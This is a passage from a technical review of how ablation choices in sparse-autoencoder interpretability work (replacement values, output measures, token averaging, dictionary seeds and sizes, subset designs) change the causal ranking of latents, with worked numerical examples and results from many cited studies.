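Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a principled way to choose the replacement. They use the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, f_a = r),\; M(x)\big)\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x; f_a = r)$ is its output with the component fixed at a constant $r$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them, for example by KL divergence. No formula gives the best $r$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

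They argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model needs about the prompt. Spoofing adds misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives later layers a combination that did not occur in training. The athlete test is a clear case of spoofing. Any replacement chosen independently of the prompt deletes all of the component's information about the prompt. So if one such replacement does more damage than another, the extra damage can't come from deletion.

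Replacing a latent with $a^*$ does the least damage because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. In the linear model with squared error, the best constant is the mean. Resampling does twice as much damage as the mean, and by this argument the additional damage is all spoofing.

Li and Janson tested their method, optimal ablation, on GPT-2's attention heads and MLP blocks with the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation, and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. The ranking of components also depended on the method. They compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes activations from the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else.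 The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

These numbers are strong evidence against zero-ablating heads and MLP blocks, whose normal outputs are rarely near zero. They are weaker evidence against zero-ablating sparse latents, which are usually zero. Like the mean, the best constant preserves anything that is the same on every prompt, so latent A in the linear example would score zero although it supplies most of the output. Li and Janson count the extra damage from zero ablation as spoofing, but it could equally be the loss of something the output always depends on. Miller and colleagues found that the better description depends on the task one has in mind.

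Optimal ablation is also awkward to use for a degradation curve. The best constants depend on which other components are missing, so each point needs its own optimisation. Li and Janson found it intractable to refit the constants for every candidate circuit when using search methods that test one connection at a time.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Replacement values that are individually normal can combine into an abnormal activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie in the disc. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same happens with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Resample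 ablation mixes latents in this way, so two latents that are never active together can end up active on the same token.

Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in real models and found that even an SAE's reconstruction with no latents removed was distributed differently from the original activations. They stress that a shift can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore its direction. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the output then changes for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

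Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect the harmful cases. They planted pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed an activation outside its usual range. By turning the pathways off, they could tell which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, an activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbours poorly predicted which had used a planted pathway, with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.62 (guessing gives 0.5).

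Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units taking values outside their natural range, but about 30% did for one type of intervention on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that modest interventions often, but not always, work through normal pathways. However, Liu and Chen swapped or shifted activations rather than removing latents one after another, and their test can miss unnatural combinations of individually normal values.

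Cumulative removal is a more extreme intervention. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have about 100 active latents per token. Removing five probably leaves a fairly normal activation, but removing all of them leaves only a constant and the SAE's reconstruction error, a combination that natural text is very unlikely to produce.

The model's normalisation steps make this worse, because they rescale what remains of the activation. Suppose the latents' total contribution has length 10 and the remainder has length 2 and is perpendicular to it, so the whole activation has length 10.2. Removing 90% of the latents' contribution leaves an activation of length 2.2, which normalisation enlarges 4.6 times to restore the usual scale. The remainder grows from 2 to 9.1 and dominates the input to the next layer. Removing one of the last few latents also has an exaggerated effect, because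 normalisation has enlarged its contribution too. The end of a curve may therefore measure how the model breaks down and be a poor guide to what each latent does in normal use.

### What image experiments add

Researchers have studied replacement values for longer in image classifiers than for latents. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven replacements for removed pixels, including zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels, in a test with 14,000 explanations. When the highest-scored pixels were removed first, the ranking of scoring methods changed markedly with the replacement. The combined measure from Blücher and colleagues had seemed to solve this problem, but it was less stable when tested with more methods and replacements.

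The instability occurs even in a linear model. Picard and colleagues prove that when pixels are replaced with zeros, the same four scores are optimal as in Fel and colleagues' proof for the penultimate layer. If random noise is added to a pixel instead, the plain gradient becomes the best score, because the output then changes by the pixel's weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's value.

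Restoration gave a more stable ranking of methods, but for a bad reason. It starts from an image made entirely of filler, and 80% of the score came from images far outside the normal distribution, so it tends to give higher scores to methods that quickly make the image look normal to the classifier. In highest-first removal, 80% of the score came from steps with fairly normal images, which is a good reason to trust the early part of a removal curve more than the end. Picard and colleagues also found that the standard replacements that removed more information produced less normal images.

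Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, try to avoid the trade-off by filling the gaps with generated content. They point out that setting pixels to zero paints them black, which could make a classifier more confident that it sees a black cat. Their method starts with noise in the removed regions and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn it into a plausible picture. It keeps the remaining pixels fixed and steers the new ones away from the original class so that they don't add evidence for it.

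The resulting images were harder to tell from normal ones. A standard detector of abnormal images had an AUC of 0.69 on them, compared with 0.90 for ordinary deletion. The classifier's confidence also fell more steadily. For integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, a rank correlation, which equals 1 when confidence falls at every step, rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

A wrong ranking can also produce a steady fall, so it is doubtful that a steady fall is a sign of a reliable evaluation, as Zhu and colleagues treat it. Their method also steers the filler away from the original class, so the filler itself may cause some of the fall. Picard and colleagues raise a different objection to generated content. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and that snow is removed, a generator asked to fill the gap will produce more snow.

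The proof for linear models also applies to latents, because it holds for any quantities that add up to an output. The complaint about black pixels is mostly irrelevant here, since a latent at zero is inactive, as most latents are on most tokens. However, removing many latents produces a combination of zeros that never occurs naturally.

The closest counterpart to generated pixels is the diffusion model in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), which learns the distribution of a language model's activations and can help keep steered activations within that distribution. Using this model to repair an ablated activation would risk the same problem as the snow, because latents often occur together and the model could put the removed latent back if the remaining ones predict it.

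### Subtracting a latent or substituting the SAE

Two interventions both go by the name of ablating a latent. One subtracts the latent's contribution and keeps the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The other runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction with that latent set to zero, which removes $\varepsilon$ as well:

$$\tilde h_{\text{substitute}} = h - \varepsilon - f_a d_a$$

Comparing this run with the intact model probably produced the flat Chronos curve. Even with the full reconstruction as the baseline, the two interventions can disagree. Suppose latent A contributes 4, the other latents 8 and the error 3, and the output equals their sum, capped at 10. Subtracting A lowers the sum from 15 to 11, so the output stays at 10. In the reconstruction, which omits the error, removing A lowers the sum from 12 to 8, so the output drops from 10 to 8.

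Keeping the error term can also distort the measured effect of an ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* puts an SAE after every layer of Gemma-2-2B, calculates each error on the original prompt and holds it fixed. The share of variance the SAEs left unexplained ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22, so the fixed errors can carry a lot of information past the removed latents. If removing an early latent changes a later activation in a way that the later SAE can't reconstruct, the fixed error also overwrites that change. Fixing the errors is still better than leaving them out, but it may underestimate the effects of early latents.

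The usual measure of reconstruction quality can hide how large the error is. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along the single dominant direction created by massive activations. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33.0% of the variance unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

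$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

In GPT-2, where $w_1$ is 0.97, the true figure is about 33 times the reported one.

The best-documented case of an ablation that adds a disturbance also involves this direction. A group of latents jointly reconstructs it, so removing one leaves the others out of balance. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such latents in each of ten models. They made up about 1% of each dictionary but accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation effect. In a follow-up on GPT-2, ranking latents by KL divergence instead of loss did not solve the problem.

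Changing the SAE did help. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in a second training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving out the first token of each text, where massive activations are often concentrated, is simpler but less dependable. It cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained 99.7%.

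### Three measures, three rankings

Even with the intervention fixed, the order of the latents can depend on the output measure. Suppose a model chooses among a right answer, a rival and one other token. Removing each of three latents changes the probabilities as follows:

| Latent removed | Right answer | Rival | Other | KL divergence | Drop in logit difference | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
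| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −1.39 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.51 |

Each latent ranks first on a different measure. Removing A changes the output distribution most, as measured by KL divergence, although the change favours the right answer. Removing B has the largest effect on the logit difference. Removing C raises the loss most but doesn't affect the logit difference, because it lowers the probabilities of the right answer and its rival by the same proportion.

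The sign matters because many components push against the answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that, across 18 language models, the contributions against a predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. When Oskin ignored the signs, a single prediction seemed to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 neurons and attention channels. On the study's main model, 53 components were enough to account for 90% of the net contribution. A ranking by KL divergence can therefore mix latents that support the answer with latents that oppose it.

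The best measure depends on the claim. Logit difference suits claims about why the model prefers one answer to another, KL divergence suits claims about its behaviour as a whole, and task loss suits claims about which latents help it perform well. Counting changed decisions is cruder, because it ignores any shift in probability that doesn't cross a threshold. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts when an AI agent needs a tool. Removing the top 10 latents changed 4 of 10 decisions, and removing the top 20 also changed 4, but the average change in probability fell from 0.431 to 0.384. Ten decisions are too few to draw strong conclusions about the monitor, but they show that the shape of an ablation curve can depend on the measure.

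The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and an ablated model gives 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80% of the original. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent.

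## From single tokens and prompts to a global ranking

Ablating a latent has a different effect at every token, even with the replacement and the output measure fixed. A global ranking is meant to hold across prompts and positions, so researchers have to combine those effects into one number per latent. That number depends on which tokens they include, and the latents to be ranked depend on how they trained the SAE.

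### Ways of averaging

Write $e_a(t)$ for the damage from ablating latent $a$ at token $t$, and $q_a$ for the share of tokens on which the latent is active. Ablating an inactive latent does nothing, so

$$\mathbb{E}_t[e_a(t)] = q_a \cdot \mathbb{E}_t\big[e_a(t) \mid f_a(t) > 0\big]$$

The average over all tokens is the average over active tokens multiplied by how often the latent is active. Some researchers skip averaging and measure the effect only at the token where the latent is most active. Here are two made-up latents:

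| Latent | Active on | Average effect, active tokens | Average effect, all tokens | Effect at most active token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.1% of tokens | 2 | 0.002 | 2.5 |
| Common | 20% of tokens | 0.05 | 0.010 | 4 |

The rare latent has 40 times the effect of the common one when it is active, but only a fifth of the common one's effect over the whole text. The common latent also ranks first in the last column, because of one atypical token.

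Averaging a latent's effect over all tokens shows how much the model's performance on the whole text depends on it. Averaging only over the tokens where the latent is active shows how much it matters when it comes up, which is more informative about a rare latent, such as one that responds only to chemistry questions. A degradation curve normally averages the output over all test prompts, so it favours common latents. For example, a rare latent may rank above a common one because it has a larger effect on its active tokens. If effects add, removing the rare latent first could give a step of 0.002, followed by a step of 0.010 for the common one. The growing steps make the order look wrong, although it is correct for effects on active tokens.

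The ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. In the earlier two-prompt example, latent A had an effect of 6 on the first kind of prompt only, and latent B had an effect of 5 on the second kind only. A ranks first only if the first kind makes up more than 5/11 of the prompts, or about 45%. Testing more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't determine what the mix should be.

### How often and how strongly

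It helps to split the effect further. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, record separately how often a latent is active and $\mu_a$, its average activation when it is. If $s_a$ is the average damage per unit of activation, then

$$\mathbb{E}_t[e_a(t)] = q_a\, \mu_a\, s_a$$

A latent can therefore rank high because it is active often, because its activations are large, or because the model is sensitive to it. These causes are hard to separate if they vary together. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that the median edit size rose from 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents to 14.76 for the most common tenth.

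Measuring damage per unit of edit size can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest latents in a trained SAE with equally rare ones in an untrained SAE. Removing the trained latents typically did 0.68 times as much damage as removing the untrained ones, but 1.69 times as much per unit of edit size.

### The token where a latent is most active

Noël points out that when each latent is measured at its most active token, the choice of token depends on the dictionary. Two SAEs can have nearly the same latent but give it slightly different activations, so that its maximum falls on a different token in each. Anyone comparing the latent's effect in the two dictionaries is then measuring it at two different tokens.

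To measure how much this matters, Noël trained six TopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and six on a middle layer of Gemma-3-1B. All six SAEs for a model started from the same weights, so each latent began with the same direction in all six. One SAE served as the reference, and each of the other five changed one training choice. Two kept their decoder directions close to the starting values, one used a lower learning rate, one allowed 41 active latents per token instead of 82, and one saw the training text in a different order.

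For a typical pair of these SAEs, the most active token was the same for only 13.9% of latents on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B. Choosing at random among each latent's active tokens would have given 3.5% on Gemma-2-2B. Agreement fell as the amount of text grew, because there were more candidate tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 18.1% with 96 sequences, 13.9% with 384 and 10.0% with 1,536.

Fully trained SAEs do better, but still not well. Noël also matched latents by decoder direction across six SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. Depending on the pair of SAEs, 30–48% of matched latents had the same top-activating token. In two pairs that Noël examined more closely, the figures were 60% and 52% for latents with almost identical directions.

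Noël then measured each latent's effect at six tokens, chosen in two ways. The first was to choose, separately for each SAE, the tokens on which the latent was most active. The second was to use the same tokens for all six SAEs, with the latent active on them in every SAE. The variation in the results splits into differences between latents, differences between SAEs, a latent-by-SAE interaction, and a remainder mostly due to differences between tokens. The interaction matters most for a ranking, because an SAE that raised every latent's effect equally would not change the order.

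| Model | Latents | Tokens used | Latent-by-SAE share of variance | Generalisability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | each SAE's own | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | shared | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | each SAE's own | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | shared | 2.4% | 0.767 |

The method sets negative estimates to zero, so the 0.0% means only that the interaction was too small to detect. Most of the apparent differences between the dictionaries' results for the latents came from measuring at different tokens.

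The last column estimates how well a ranking from one dictionary would carry over to another:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_a}{v_a + v_{ab} + v_e/n}$$

Here $v_a$ is the variance between latents, $v_{ab}$ the latent-by-SAE interaction and $v_e$ the remainder. Noël describes $n$ as the number of SAEs, but the formula fits a ranking from one SAE that averages $n$ tokens per latent. Both numbers are six here. The coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between two such sets of measurements from different SAEs. If the measurements are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.738 means that two randomly chosen latents swap order between SAEs about 24% of the time. At 0.869 they swap about 16% of the time, and neighbours in the ranking would swap far more often.

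The interaction is part of the coefficient's denominator, so the higher coefficient is not separate evidence for shared tokens. In an earlier analysis by Noël, 16.9% of the variance was between latents, 12.5% was in the interaction and 67.4% was in the remainder, which gives a coefficient of 0.415. If the interaction were zero and nothing else changed, the coefficient would be 0.60.

In that earlier analysis, Noël tested each SAE on its own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent, but withdrew this conclusion after the comparison with shared tokens. The large remainder is still a problem because it means that a latent's effect within one SAE varied greatly from token to token. A token's place in the text and the latent's activation there explained only 0.5% of that variation. Using the same token in every SAE makes the measurements comparable, but that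 token may still be atypical of the latent.

The experiment also has limits. Of the 240 latents Noël began with on each model, only 93 and 53 had six suitable shared tokens. The excluded latents were those whose most active tokens agreed least, so the table probably understates the problem and may not describe those latents well. The rule for choosing shared tokens also affected the results somewhat. A second rule, less biased towards tokens on which all six SAEs agreed, again gave 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B but 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B. It left only 36 latents on Gemma-3-1B, where the gain in the coefficient was no longer distinguishable from zero. Both models are from one family, and Noël trained the SAEs on only 12 million tokens.

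The most important restriction is that the SAEs share starting weights. This makes it reasonable to treat a latent in one SAE as the same unit in the other five, an assumption that may not hold for independently trained SAEs.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single latent in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than ReLU ones.

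Missing latents would do little harm to a ranking if they all ranked near the bottom. Gerasimov and colleagues found something close to this in 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. By a looser test based on decoder directions alone, 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions.

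The upper part of a ranking should usually be more reproducible than the lower part. Delisle and Tan's result for GPT-2 is a serious exception, since almost none of the top 50 latents reappeared in a second SAE. Their result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents, in which such a small group would have little influence.

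Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents together span much the same subspace in every run. Two SAEs may span the same plane with different pairs of latent directions. Removing the whole plane can then have the same effect in both SAEs, even though the latents in one pair have no counterparts in the other.

Even a close match in direction doesn't guarantee a similar effect. Li (2026) tested this on image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablating a latent and, separately, its match from another seed, then comparing the changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. The pass rate was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Almost no control pairs passed, so the matches are informative.

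A formula for the same error at the edited layer shows why matching directions can fail:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.67, far above the limit of 0.25, because the latents are too often active on different tokens even though their directions are nearly the same.

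A pass doesn't guarantee a similar rank either. If the match has exactly the same pattern of effects at half the size, the error is 0.25 and the pair passes, but halving a latent's effects could move it far down a ranking.

### What splitting does to a rank

Latents also change when researchers train larger dictionaries. A broad latent can split into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

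*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a simple model of splitting. The new latents keep the old one's direction and divide its active tokens among them, so at each of those tokens exactly one new latent does what the old one did. It follows that their average effects over all tokens add up to the old latent's. Suppose a latent splits evenly in two while an unrelated latent stays the same:

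| Latent | Active on | Average effect, active tokens | Average effect, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 4% of tokens | 1.0 | 0.040 |
| Each half after it | 2% of tokens | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| Unrelated latent | 3% of tokens | 0.9 | 0.027 |

Splitting the latent into two halves doesn't change the model, but it can change the ranking. Over all tokens, the original latent ranks above the unrelated one, but both halves rank below the unrelated one. Over active tokens, the order doesn't change. At the most active token, one half keeps the original's measurement and the other gets a new one from a different token. The degradation curve also changes, because removing the same contribution now takes two steps instead of one.

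Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes latents that seem to track a word's first letter but stay inactive on some words that begin with it. On those words, a latent for the specific word carries the letter information instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports an example with the word "short". Ablating the latent that had absorbed the letter lowered the logit of the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The latent for words that start with S therefore got no credit on "short", although the model was using the first letter. Across a range of dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35.

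SAE training encourages absorption because activating one latent for "short" is sparser than activating one for the word and another for its first letter. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the new latents covers whatever the others do not. In a ranking over all tokens, absorption lowers the general first-letter latent because it is active less often, and raises the latent for "short" because it carries information about both the word and the letter.

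Larger dictionaries can also combine latents. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine latents for combinations such as "blue square". Suppose that all combinations are equally common, removing a colour does 3 points of damage, and removing a shape does 1. In the small SAE, each colour latent has an average effect of 1 and each shape latent has an average effect of 0.33. In the larger SAE, each latent is active on a ninth of the inputs, and removing it does 4 points of damage there, so all nine tie at 0.44. The ranking no longer shows that colour matters more than shape.

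Such changes may not stop at any dictionary size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. Latents also don't always get steadily narrower as dictionaries grow. In an example from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), a small dictionary had one latent for a family of tokens beginning with "a". A middle-sized dictionary had only narrower latents, and the largest had the broad latent again.

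Some latents are more consistent across dictionary sizes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks its position in a line of text. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the range of positions in much the same way, though with some splitting. The effect of dictionary size on rank therefore has to be tested for the particular latents being ranked.

### Single-token latents across models and dictionaries

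Latents that respond to one word are easier to compare, because it is clear which word's logit to check. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated such latents in several models and averaged the change in the word's logit over every position where the latent was active. (The paper does report where it measured effects, although Noël lists it among five that don't.) In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family, removing these latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing matched latents did.

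Statistical significance can hide how uneven the effects are. With Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the median drop was 0.0024, while the mean drop in the last quarter of layers was 0.262. Noël found a similar concentration in nine Gemma Scope SAEs, where the top 5% of sampled latents accounted for 36–73% of the total effect. This unevenness is another reason to rank latents in tiers.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the layer, but the pattern varies with the measure and the model. On Gemma-2-2B, the average drop in the first quarter of layers was 0.020, a thirteenth of that in the last quarter, while the disruption to later layers was about seven times as large for latents in early layers. A ranking that mixes layers would therefore favour late latents if it used the drop and early ones if it used the disruption. On Llama-3.1-8B, the drop in the logit was largest in the second layer,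 at 1.83, and only 0.11 in the second-to-last.

The effect of an ablation can vary with the dictionary even when the model, layer and word stay the same. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for "al" lowered the logit of that word by 0.38 with a Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens. However, the two latents are probably not the same unit, since the automatic description of the first is "the word et" and that of the second is the citation abbreviation "et al."

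A more controlled comparison varied only the number of active latents in TopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The average drop shrank from 0.152 with 25 active latents per token to 0.094 with 50, 0.060 with 75 and 0.036 with 100, as would be expected if more latents share the same work. But the relation was very weak for individual latents, with a rank correlation of 0.077. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own activation threshold, showed no such trend.

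Cho and colleagues also compare SAE families across models. After ablation with LlamaScope SAEs, the word usually stayed near its original rank in the model's predictions, which they interpret as redundancy. This happened less often with most of the other SAEs. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other families only on other models, so the difference could come from the models. The comparisons within Gemma-2-2B are better evidence that the dictionary matters.

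### What "global" can mean

A global ranking can reasonably mean that removing latent A does more damage than removing latent B, on average over a distribution of prompts. The ranking has to specify the model, the dictionary, the prompt distribution and the position rule, such as all tokens, all active tokens or a fixed shared set.

We can sometimes drop one of these conditions. If A does more damage than B on every kind of prompt, averaged over all tokens, it also does more on any mixture of those prompts, so the ranking doesn't depend on the mixture. This doesn't hold for the average over active tokens. Suppose A's average effect when active is 10 on code and 2 on prose, while B's is 9 on code and 1 on prose, so A leads on both. If A is active on 1% of code tokens and 9% of prose tokens, and B on 9% and 1%, then on an equal mixture of code and prose tokens A averages 2.8 and B averages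 8.2.

A claim that doesn't depend on the dictionary is harder to support, because latents A and B need recognisable counterparts in other dictionaries before anyone can check their order there. If a latent has split or has no match, the claim may have to be about a group of latents or the subspace they span.

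## Experiments that can support a stronger causal claim

A shortlist of 50 latents has about 10^15 possible subsets. A degradation curve tests at most 50 of them, each containing the one before. Researchers can learn much more by removing other subsets. Different choices of subsets supply missing evidence for different premises of the argument from curve to ranking, but no single choice does so for every premise.

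### Removing random subsets

Researchers can test whether the effects of removing features are additive on their own shortlist by reusing the coin-flip design of Ma and colleagues. They would remove many random subsets of the shortlist, fit an additive model and a pairwise model to some of the results, and test both models on the rest.

In the "or" model, either A or B supplies 10 points and C adds 3. Each letter is 1 if the latent is present and 0 if it has been removed. The best additive fit is $2.5 + 5A + 5B + 3C$, which is wrong by 2.5 points on all eight subsets. The pairwise fit, $10A + 10B + 3C - 10AB$, is exact, and its last term shows that A and B can replace each other.

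The cost depends on the number of latents. Ma and colleagues used 384 runs per prompt for 16 latents. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ runs for $n$ units, a rule of thumb from the theory of recovering sparse signals. At the upper end, that gives:

| Latents | Additive coefficients | Pairwise coefficients | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
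| 16 | 17 | 137 | 512 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,276 | 2,258 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | about 50 million | about 1.1 million |

With 50 latents, an ordinary regression would have fewer than two runs per pairwise coefficient, which is too few. Butler and colleagues instead fit decision trees, which detect interactions most easily among units that also have effects of their own. When they tested words and image patches, strong interactions nearly always came with strong effects from smaller groups of the same units.

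The trees could easily miss two latents that only balance each other, where removing either one alone does damage but removing both does not. Each latent's effect is zero when averaged over whether the other is present, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that trees do badly on interactions between variables that have no average effect individually. The balanced latents that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 resemble this case, so this weakness may matter in practice.

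Butler and colleagues also zeroed random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. Llama kept more accuracy when they chose which heads to delete using their interaction model rather than an additive one. Interactions, especially within a layer, made up a larger share of the effects in later layers. Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend for latents. The two experiments used different units and output measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but it isn't safe to assume that effects are additive just because a layer is late.

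### How many to remove at once

Using coin flips to decide which features to remove takes out half the shortlist on average, which may take the model far from normal use. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed a smaller share. They worked mainly with image classifiers, including a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, and removed a random 5% of the filters 100,000 times. They then fitted an additive model for each image and used it to predict the effects of new removals. The predictions correlated at 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up single-ablation effects.

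Single-ablation effects therefore predict the joint effect poorly when more than 1,100 filters are ablated at once. Even the fitted model explains only about 42% of the variance (0.65 squared), far less than the 92–98% that Ma and colleagues found with 16 latents. Some of the shortfall may be estimation error, because the model's 22,720 coefficients were estimated from 100,000 runs. Filters in an image classifier may also interact more than latents do. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings from 16 units extend to thousands.

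Removing fewer units at a time makes backups harder to detect. If each latent in the "or" model has a 5% chance of removal, A and B are both missing in only 0.25% of runs, and C ranks first. A paper that uses this design therefore has to report the removal rate.

Whether effects look additive also depends on the strength of each edit. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution, the leftover interaction shrank and the additive model ordered the subsets better in eight of nine settings. A check that uses partial removal therefore can't establish additivity for full removal. Using too few runs causes the opposite error, because the fitted model's mistakes then look like interactions.

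Ma and colleagues also prove a limit on ordering errors. If the best additive model leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, the pairs of subsets that it puts in the wrong order account for at most 5% of the total squared difference between pairs. This guarantee is about sets of latents. For single latents, one needs an interval for the difference between two coefficients. With fair coin flips, $M$ runs and a leftover standard deviation of $\sigma$, the 95% interval is roughly

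$$(\hat\beta_a - \hat\beta_b) \pm 1.96 \cdot \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 2.5, 384 runs give a margin of 0.7, which is enough to separate latents with coefficients of 5 and 3. Separating two latents whose coefficients differ by 0.1 takes about 19,000 runs on the same prompt. Interactions left out of the model increase $\sigma$, so they make latents with adjacent ranks harder to separate.

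### Removing a known set first

A random design detects a backup only if it often removes everything that the backup could replace. If six latents are interchangeable and a coin flip decides whether to remove each one, the five that a given latent could replace are all removed in only 3% of runs. When researchers already know the main latents, they can remove those deliberately and measure all the others again, as Gong and colleagues did to find backup heads in GPT-2.

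For 500 candidates, this takes 1,000 single ablations per prompt, 500 in the intact model and 500 after removing the known set. Repeating the second 500 with 20 matched control sets adds 10,000 ablations. The controls are worth running because without them, a larger effect might only mean that the model becomes more fragile after any removal.

If another latent's effect rises after the removal, as B's does in the "or" model when A is removed, that latent may be a backup. If its effect falls, as in the "and" model, the latents depend on each other or overlap. A fall to zero also violates the condition that Zheng and Raskutti's minimum score relies on.

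The method finds only replacements for the removed set. If a replacement has a backup of its own, finding that backup takes another round of ablation, and each round moves the model further from its normal state.

### Ablating unimportant parts in any combination

A ranking also implies that the output hardly depends on the latents at the bottom. Removing them all together is a weak test of this, because their effects may cancel. Suppose that, of 100 low-ranked latents, half raise the output by 0.1 each and half lower it by 0.1 each. Removing all of them leaves the output unchanged, removing a random amount of each typically changes it by about 0.3, and removing only the 50 that raise it lowers it by 5.

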